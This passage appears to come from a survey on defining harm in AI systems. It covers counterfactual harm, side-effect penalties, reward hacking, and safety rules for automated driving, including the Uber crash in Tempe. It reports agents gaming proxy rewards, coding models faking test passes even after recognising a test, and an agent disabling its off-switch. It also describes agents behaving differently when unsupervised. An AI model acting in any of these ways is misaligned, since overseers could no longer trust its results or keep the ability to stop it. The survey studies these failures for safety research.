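It still needs a utility for each outcome, and the choice of utilities can reverse the ranking of treatments. Suppose death scores 0 and the two kinds of cure score 9 and 10. If the three forms of tuberculosis score 3, 4 and 5, from worst to best, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If they score 1, 5 and 8, no treatment ranks first and strong antibiotics rank last.

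Interventionist harm also can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. How much this matters depends on whose decision it is. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer either, since both offer an 80% chance and nobody can tell in advance whom treatment 2 will kill. A doctor may have a reason to prefer treatment 1, if causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The disagreement between the two definitions seems to depend more on that claim about responsibility than on the mathematics.

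### Changing the person's group instead of the action

Fairness researchers use causal models too, but they usually change a different variable. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires predictions to stay the same when a person's sensitive attribute changes in a causal model, as Li, Wu and Shi (2026) summarise it in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For groups a and b, one can write this as

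Pr(Ŷ would be 1 if the person belonged to a | what is known about them) = Pr(Ŷ would be 1 if the person belonged to b | what is known about them)

Changing a person's group also changes everything that group membership causes. In the hypothetical hospital from the previous section, a Black patient with four chronic conditions had a predicted cost of $6,400 and missed the $8,000 cut-off for a care programme. If being white would have raised spending on the same four conditions to $8,000, the patient would have got in, so the algorithm fails the test even if race isn't one of its inputs. But this conclusion depends on the causal model, because if racial inequality also affects how many conditions people develop, changing the patient's race would change that number.

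Counterfactual harm keeps the patient's race fixed and changes what the hospital does. If the default is to have no programme at all, the algorithm didn't harm the patient by leaving them out. If the default is to rank patients by illness, it may have done. (Relative harm in the lending case also compares one rule with another, but only for a group's average.)

A system can pass either test and fail the other. A hospital that gives everyone treatment 2 is counterfactually fair, because no patient's group affects the decision, but it harms 10% of patients. Now suppose a hospital treats nobody by default, then starts giving treatment 1 only to men. It harms nobody compared with that default, but it is not counterfactually fair, because some women would have received the treatment if they had been men.

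### Treatment over time

Li and colleagues extend the probability of harm to a series of decisions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, or from past records, which actions lead to the best total outcome. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication in half the cases. Surgery first and medication second gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to 1/4.

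Their method subtracts a penalty from the outcome at each step:

adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the probability, for patients in the same recorded condition, that the chosen action does worse than a reference action. Calculating it requires an assumption about how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. Suppose surgery is one unit better than medication on average, and the outcomes of each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With no correlation, surgery harms 24% of patients. With a correlation of 0.5 it harms 16%, and with a perfect correlation it harms nobody. No data can reveal the correlation, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

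The paper tests the method on 60 months of HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients, although it describes the data as real-world. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β = 5 and an assumed correlation of zero, the harm-averse policy had a 70% lower harm rate (8.1%) and a 16% worse average outcome (5.11). For the policy that ignored harm, the paper reports the same 26.8% at all three correlations it tried, which is odd because its formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation.

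The harm rate compares outcomes only within each step. If surgery today weakens a patient next month, the damage lowers the later outcome but doesn't count as harm from the surgery.

### Harm along separate causal paths

A drug can fight a disease and poison the patient at the same time. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, measure these effects separately. Let Y(a, M(b)) be a patient's health with treatment a and the level of toxicity that treatment b would have caused, where 1 means the drug and 0 means standard care. They define three probabilities:

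- **Direct harm:** Pr{Y(1, M(0)) < Y(0, M(0))}, the chance that the drug makes the patient worse off even with toxicity held at its usual level.
- **Indirect harm:** Pr{Y(1, M(1)) < Y(1, M(0))}, the chance that the change in toxicity makes the patient worse off.
- **Total harm:** Pr{Y(1, M(1)) < Y(0, M(0))}, the chance that the patient ends up worse off overall.

Direct and indirect harm don't add up to total harm. Suppose the drug's direct effect lowers health from 1 to 0 for half the patients, and its indirect effect restores it to 1. For the other half, the direct effect raises health from 0 to 1 and the indirect effect lowers it back to 0. Everyone ends up as healthy as they would have been without the drug, so total harm is zero, but direct and indirect harm are both 50%.

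These probabilities compare outcomes that nobody can observe in the same person, so Yan and colleagues calculate bounds on them. They apply the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families housing vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer nevertheless left between 34% and 48% of adults with worse mental health than they would have had without it. The range is 32% to 46% for harm through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty, 4% to 94%, is too wide to reveal much.

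The lower bound of 34% is surprisingly high. It implies that the offer clearly worsened mental health for many types of family, even though the average improved. Estimation error could make such losses appear where there were none, although in simulations the method tended to set the lower bounds slightly too low. Separating direct from indirect harm requires a further assumption, because the experiment randomised the vouchers but not how poor a neighbourhood each family ended up in. If some unrecorded trait affected both a family's choice of neighbourhood and its members' mental health, the bounds on direct and indirect harm could be wrong.

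## Simulated agents and departures from the designer's intent

Causal definitions of harm compare what happened to someone with what would have happened under another action. Much AI safety research instead uses what the system's designer wanted as the standard.

### Accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the deployed system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper also uses the looser phrase "unintended and harmful behavior", which, like Leveson's definition, doesn't require surprise.

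Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by what went wrong in the design, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **The objective is wrong.** The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster, or switches off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- **The objective is right but too expensive to check often.** The robot can't ask about every object it finds, so it throws out a phone along with the sweet wrappers.
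- **The objective is right but the learning goes badly.** The robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or uses habits from the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Most of the formal work concerns wrong objectives. The broken vase is a side effect, or damage to something the objective leaves out. Switching off the camera is reward hacking, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose.

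### A visible reward and a hidden score

Measuring departures from a designer's intent requires writing that intent down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this for a set of small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each room has a reward, which the agent observes and learns to maximise, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which expresses what the designers want. The paper calls a room a specification problem if the reward and performance function differ. If they are the same and the room is difficult for another reason, such as a lava lake that shifts between training and testing, the paper calls it a robustness problem.

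In one room, a box blocks the agent's direct path to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step loses 1. The agent can push the box but not pull it, so pushing it down leaves it permanently in a corner. If the agent takes a longer path and pushes the box sideways, it can push the box back later. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. The step counts in the table are illustrative.

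| Route | Steps | Visible reward | Hidden penalty | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 5 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 7 | 43 | 0 | 43 |

An agent that maximises the visible reward traps the box, although the designers prefer the other route by 8 points.

The hidden score also allows harm to be traded against speed, because it deducts as much for a trapped box as for ten steps. If the safe route took 16 steps, it would score 34, and trapping the box would be better even by the designers' own standard. An agent that does nothing never disturbs the box, but it loses a point for each of the 100 steps an episode can last and scores −100. Leike and colleagues accept this result because they want the score to cover the task as well as safety.

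The experiments in "AI Safety Gridworlds" are now mainly of historical interest. They used A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms that were recent in 2017, each trained for a million steps per room. In the box room and three others, both algorithms learned to earn a high reward but did badly on the hidden score. In a boat race that gave 3 points for each arrow tile entered in the right direction, the agents moved back and forth over the same tile instead of completing laps. In a garden that rewarded them for tomatoes that looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered.

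Leike and colleagues expected these failures because neither algorithm could learn about the hidden score. The results are therefore better evidence about incomplete rewards than about the two algorithms. Researchers still use the rooms. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the layout and possible moves to agents without mentioning safety, and the agents have to learn from experience what is dangerous.

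### Penalties for side effects

A designer who thinks of the box in advance can simply penalise trapping it. It is harder to penalise damage that nobody thought of. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty for disturbing the environment:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state of the environment after the agent acts, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around a vase to avoid the penalty but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

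One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This fails in the box room. An agent that pushes the box sideways and then back ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either route. Both routes get the maximum penalty of 1, and the shorter one still scores higher.

Relative reachability instead measures how much the agent's options shrink:

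d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over all states x of max{reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0}

N is the number of states, and reach(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version falls gradually from 1 as the journey gets longer.) Suppose the room has 100 states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing the box into the corner puts 60 of them out of reach, and pushing it sideways puts 10, so the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. If the penalty applies once and β is 10, the short route scores 45 − 6 = 39 and the long one 43 − 1 = 42. The long route scores higher for any β above 4.

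Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of auxiliary goals in place of states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

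Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner lowers the first to 2, for a penalty of 8/20 = 0.4. Pushing it sideways lowers the first only to 9, for a penalty of 1/20 = 0.05.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to make their agent avoid side effects. They argue that a stuck box or a broken vase interferes with many different goals, so an agent that stays able to achieve random goals will probably stay able to achieve the one the designer intended too.

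This penalty counts gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to a shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve later, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction as the baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered all changes. But penalising every change also discourages useful ones.

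The agent's behavior also depends on the penalty's weight, λ. In Turner and colleagues' rooms, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The adjusted reward for finishing is 1 − λ, and when λ is above 1 the agent never finishes.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The *starting state* is the state of the environment when the agent started. *Inaction* is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had never done anything. *Stepwise inaction* is the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

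They tested the baselines in the box room and in two rooms with conveyor belts. One belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi. The other carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
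|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish off the belt | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase | Saves it | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves it |
| Box | Pushes it sideways | Pushes it sideways | Pushes it sideways |

If the baseline is the starting state, a person eating sushi counts as irreversible damage, so the agent prevents it. If the baseline is inaction, a vase that the agent rescues from a conveyor belt counts as a disturbance, because it would have broken had the agent done nothing. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and puts the vase back on the belt to break. A stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it.

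Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has done no visible damage one step later, so the comparison has to follow the futures with and without the action until the vase breaks. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent failed their off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, under this baseline, the car would receive no penalty for spilling its passengers' coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving. Choosing the default action for counterfactual harm raises the same difficulty.

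The rooms are tiny, and computing exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced more complex environments, where trained agents performed their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concluded that the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight are all hard to choose in practice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) partly addresses the last problem by adjusting the weight, λ, while the system runs, in a way that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, although someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

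### Two definitions of reward hacking

Side-effect penalties deal with what a reward leaves out. A reward can also be a poor proxy for the task, and researchers have defined this failure in two main ways. Both refer to a policy π, an agent's rule for choosing actions. Below, V_true(π) is the policy's expected total reward by the designer's real standard, and V_proxy(π) is its expected total reward by the standard the agent maximises.

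Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

V_proxy(π′) > V_proxy(π) and V_true(π′) < V_true(π)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may ignore the kitchen, but it never prefers a plan that the owner considers worse.

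This holds only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the two-room proxy reward. A robot that cleans just the attic, and only a random half of the time, is worth 0.5 on average under both measures. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the value to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can nearly always be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Except in those two cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward's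 sum and lowers the other's. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that do almost as well as possible on the proxy. But if the agent must choose from a fixed, finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that training would never produce. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward could count as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, though this omission doesn't make the reward any worse for training the robot. Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking.

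Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition under which almost every proxy fails can't distinguish reasonable proxies from bad ones. They begin with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse than the reference:

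V_true(π) < V_true(π_reference)

One of their tests simulates a highway on which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants to minimise total commuting time but rewards average speed, a sensible proxy because faster traffic normally means shorter commutes. The cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Proxies for controlling an epidemic, giving insulin, watering tomatoes and training a language model failed in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues also cite the health care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need as a real case of reward hacking, although under their definition it would qualify only if it chose patients worse than some reference method did.

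Their definition leads to a guarantee. Let G_true and G_proxy be the policy's gains over the reference, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far its behaviour departs from the reference. Then

G_true ≥ (1/r) × [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee also requires that the policy do only things that the reference policy sometimes does.

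Training with a χ² penalty raised the true reward in the traffic test to −1,150, about twice as good as the reference. However, that result is for the best penalty weight Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't be sure of picking that weight.

The two definitions can give different results for the same system. Suppose a reference model solves 40 of 100 programming tasks. After training to pass tests, it passes the tests for 90, solving 45 and faking 45. If the true reward is the number of tasks solved, it has risen from 40 to 45, so no reward hacking has occurred by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. If each fake also subtracts one point, the true reward falls to 0 and reward hacking has occurred. The rewards are hackable in both cases by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a model could fake all 90.

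### Coding models that cheat

Studies of language models mostly count cases of cheating directly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models on hard tasks, chosen because the models solved them only some of the time. The models tended to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, and some kept cheating even after recognising that they were in a test environment. The paper deliberately doesn't rank the models. Cheating may be less common in everyday programming, where more tasks are easy.

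Cheating is hard to count because a solution that cheats can pass the tests and look like a success. *ImpossibleBench* addresses this by changing the tests of programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used this benchmark on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that training the model to have a particular character didn't prevent reward hacking.

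Another solution reuses the design of the gridworlds. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models on the verdicts of a lenient evaluator and keeps a strict one for auditing. If 80% of a model's programs pass the lenient evaluator and 60% pass the strict one, the 20-point gap measures the apparent success that the strict evaluator rejects.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports how often small open models cheated after training. On problems from the programming site LeetCode, 14% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, and the rate for two other models was 10%. Rates were higher on an easier set of problems, perhaps because cheating on hard problems is harder. These figures show that training can produce cheating, but not how often commercial coding assistants cheat.

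### Harm that somebody intended

The designer's wishes are the standard in all these measurements. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tested this approach on real cases and found that it left out important harms.

Subscribers sued Netflix for exposing private viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. The competition served the company's purpose, but subscribers lost privacy because of what Netflix had chosen to do. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without the legal threat. They add that whoever controls a system can knowingly set priorities that conflict with the interests of people with less influence. Such harm is not accidental, because whoever controls the system intends it or at least accepts it.

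Some harms also occur before a system takes any action. Raji and Dobbe mention poorly paid workers who label disturbing images and the collection of millions of faces to train recognition software. A penalty on the agent's side effects can't register these harms. The word "unexpected" excludes others: companies that test unfinished cars on public roads expect them to fail sometimes. (Accidents can also happen when every component works as designed.)

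Amodei and colleagues name privacy, fairness and economic effects as separate problems that deserve support, and set them aside to concentrate on accidents. This seems a fair defence of the paper's limited scope, but it doesn't answer Khlaaf's objection to equating safety with the designer's intent.

### Who bears the loss

A well-meaning designer can overlook a harm by adding everyone's outcomes together. In the traffic simulation, the true reward is total commuting time. Suppose 100 drivers are on the highway and 10 are on the ramps, and each takes 30 minutes to get to work, for a total of 3,300 minutes. A new policy cuts the highway drivers' journeys to 20 minutes but lengthens the ramp drivers' journeys to 90, so the total falls to 2,900 minutes. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the policy is an improvement, although the ramp drivers' journeys now take three times as long.

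The mathematics allows a designer to include such losses. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty for disparities between groups to the quantity that training minimises. But the designer has to choose the groups and the penalty's weight. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, described the subject as still "nascent".

Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and note that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. The penalties described above instead measure the agent's own options. For example, an agent that locks a door and keeps the key can still reach every room, so undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty, even if people are trapped inside.

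*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own, with weights that range from self-centred to selfless. Suppose someone else uses the box room and has an expected reward of 20 if the box is free and 5 if it is stuck. If the agent gives that person weight w, the short route is worth 45 + 5w and the long one 43 + 20w, so the agent takes the long route whenever w is above about 0.13. But if a third person would gain 15 from having the box out of the way, and the agent gives both people the same weight, the gain cancels the loss and the agent takes the short route, trapping the box.

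The agent also needs information about what other people want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) assumes that others value some of the same things the agent does, which fails when their interests differ. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) instead splits the penalty for a side effect according to how much each agent contributed, such as when several warehouse robots carrying large shelves block a corridor together. This identifies which robots caused the harm, but the effect on people who needed to use the corridor is reflected only in the size of the penalty.

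## Automated driving and safety under assumptions

The penalties in the previous section discourage harm, but an agent will still cause it if the reward is large enough. Engineers who build vehicles and robots often want a stricter kind of safety, in which the system never enters certain states. They can sometimes prove this, but the guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions about the world are true.

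### Staying out of forbidden states

Reachability analysis makes this idea exact. The state x records everything relevant at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a car and the people near it. The forbidden set F contains the states that must never occur, such as those in which the car touches a person. A disturbance is anything the car doesn't control, from a gust of wind to a pedestrian's next step, and W is the range of disturbances that the engineers allow for. The reachable set is then

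R(t) = all states x that some disturbances within W could produce at time t

and the system is safe if no forbidden state is ever reachable:

R(t) ∩ F = ∅ for every t

Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres from a car's path, the car will have passed in 1.2 seconds, and the engineers assume that nobody on foot moves faster than 2 metres per second. Under that assumption, the pedestrian can move at most 2.4 metres before the car has passed, so the car can continue. Someone sprinting at 4 metres per second could cover 4.8 metres, and the car could hit them, but the calculation would still be correct because a sprint lies outside W.

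Unlike expected loss, this definition doesn't average anything. It covers every disturbance inside W, however unlikely, and none outside it, however common.

Engineers can't make W as wide as possible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't rule out that the drivers around it will steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that a car that had to avoid every such situation would never leave the car park. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one way to narrow W, in which Althoff and colleagues calculate the areas that other road users could reach, but leave out any behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible for a crash. The events that the proof must cover therefore depend on a judgement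 about blame.

### The following-distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye build a similar judgement into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows the rules may still be in an accident but should never cause one. The rules are an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

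"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" favors rules over test mileage because fatal accidents are rare. Human drivers have about one per million hours of driving. A car with the same rate would have a 37% chance of completing a million-hour test without a fatal accident, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the car was safer than a human driver. Demonstrating that it was a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start over after any change to the car's planning software.

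The simplest of the rules is not to hit the car in front. It requires a gap of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond before it starts to brake
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least that it will brake afterwards
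- B, the most that the front car will brake

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, and the third is the distance it needs to stop. The last term is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². The required gap is

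d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

Under RSS, any smaller gap is a dangerous situation, and the rear car has to brake until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. To prove that this prevents a collision, it is enough to check the gap at the start and at the end. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and d is exactly large enough to keep it from reaching zero at the end. Since every dangerous situation ends without a collision, the same argument applies to the next one, and so on for the whole journey.

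*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, to prove that no collisions occur in its model. It also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and added monitors that check whether a simulated car still behaves as the model assumes.

### When an assumption fails

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed values, as these examples at 20 m/s show.

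| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes by only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes by only 3 m/s², front car by at most 6 m/s² | 50.4 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Suppose rain reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², but its software still uses a value of 4. It keeps a gap of 40.4 metres, the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car hits it at 10.5 m/s, or about 23 mph. The proof is valid, but its premise about the rear car's braking is false. Rain would probably reduce the front car's braking too, but even if that car braked at only 6 m/s², the rear car would hit it at 7.8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet or icy roads, but the software then needs accurate information about road conditions.

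More cautious values make the guarantee hold more often but reduce traffic flow. The last row of the table amounts to assuming that the front car is already standing still. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the required gap, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,590 cars an hour with the original values and 1,020 with the most cautious ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since they determine what drivers may expect of each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that RSS's boundary between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

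The rule also ignores severity. With the original values, a gap one metre too short could lead to a collision at 2.8 m/s, which might dent a bumper, while a gap 20 metres too short could lead to a collision at 12.6 m/s, which could kill someone. RSS classes both gaps simply as dangerous.

### Declaring the assumptions

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hardware faults and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety from nominal safety, which is whether a car makes safe decisions, assuming all its hardware and software work. They wrote in 2017 that no standard covered nominal safety.

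In its guidance, the US government asks developers to describe some of their assumptions. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash, traces the history of this guidance. A 2016 federal policy introduced the *operational design domain*, a statement of the speeds, roads, areas and environmental conditions for which a company designed its system. A second policy in 2017 listed this among 12 topics for a safety self-assessment, but submission was voluntary, and the regulator didn't approve or reject the assessments it received. The NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having the regulator evaluate them.

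An operational design domain describes a car's surroundings but not how other people behave in them. It might exclude snow, for example, without stating the software's assumptions about how hard the car in front will brake or where people will cross.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry, lit road along a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

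The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
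| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test drivers had encountered people doing so and were trained for it.

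A correct distance rule wouldn't have solved this problem. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero, and the values used earlier give a safe distance of 65.4 metres at 20 m/s, roughly the car's speed. The car was that far from Herzberg about three and a half seconds before the impact. But a planner applies the rule to obstacles it predicts will be in the car's path, and at that moment the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

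The car had about 22 metres left when it finally predicted a collision, but it needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set on automatic braking. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash within its braking limit, it would not brake hard to make the collision less severe. It would only sound an alert and slow down gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before the impact.

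Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The design depended on an operator to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator that evening was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time. But it also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash,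 Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. (Whether a system detects some pedestrians less reliably than others is a separate question, which the Tempe record can't answer.)

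A definition of safety based on responsibility might have excluded this death. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement. If engineers left such crossings out of W because they were the pedestrian's fault, the car could have a valid safety proof and still kill her. RSS offers more protection, because it requires a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another and to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes, although someone still has to decide which mistakes are reasonable.

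### What the designer's intent leaves out

The crash was an accident under the designer-intent definition, since nobody at Uber wanted it. Raji and Dobbe argue that this approach still directs attention to the wrong place. Amodei and colleagues look for the flaw in the technical design, which in this case would be the software that misclassified Herzberg. But Uber expected its unfinished system to make errors, so the important question is whether the company had arranged for somebody to catch them.

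The crash only superficially resembles "absent supervision", a problem from the gridworlds in which an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away. Uber's managers could have supervised the operators by reviewing recordings from cameras in the cars, but they rarely did. An analysis of the agent's reward or training would not reveal this or the decision to remove the second operator.

Raji and Dobbe overstate the official finding when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the safety culture. The finding still supports their main argument, because the contributing factors at Uber were organisational.

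They make a similar point about a Tesla that crashed into a lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016 while Autopilot was steering. The driver could have overridden the system at any time. In the language of AI safety, the car was interruptible, but this didn't help a driver who had come to rely on the automation and wasn't ready to act.

### Accidents without a broken part

The NTSB found no mechanical defect that contributed to the Tempe crash, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure. The software handled each new label and the final emergency as Uber had designed it to, although the misclassification itself could be called a failure.

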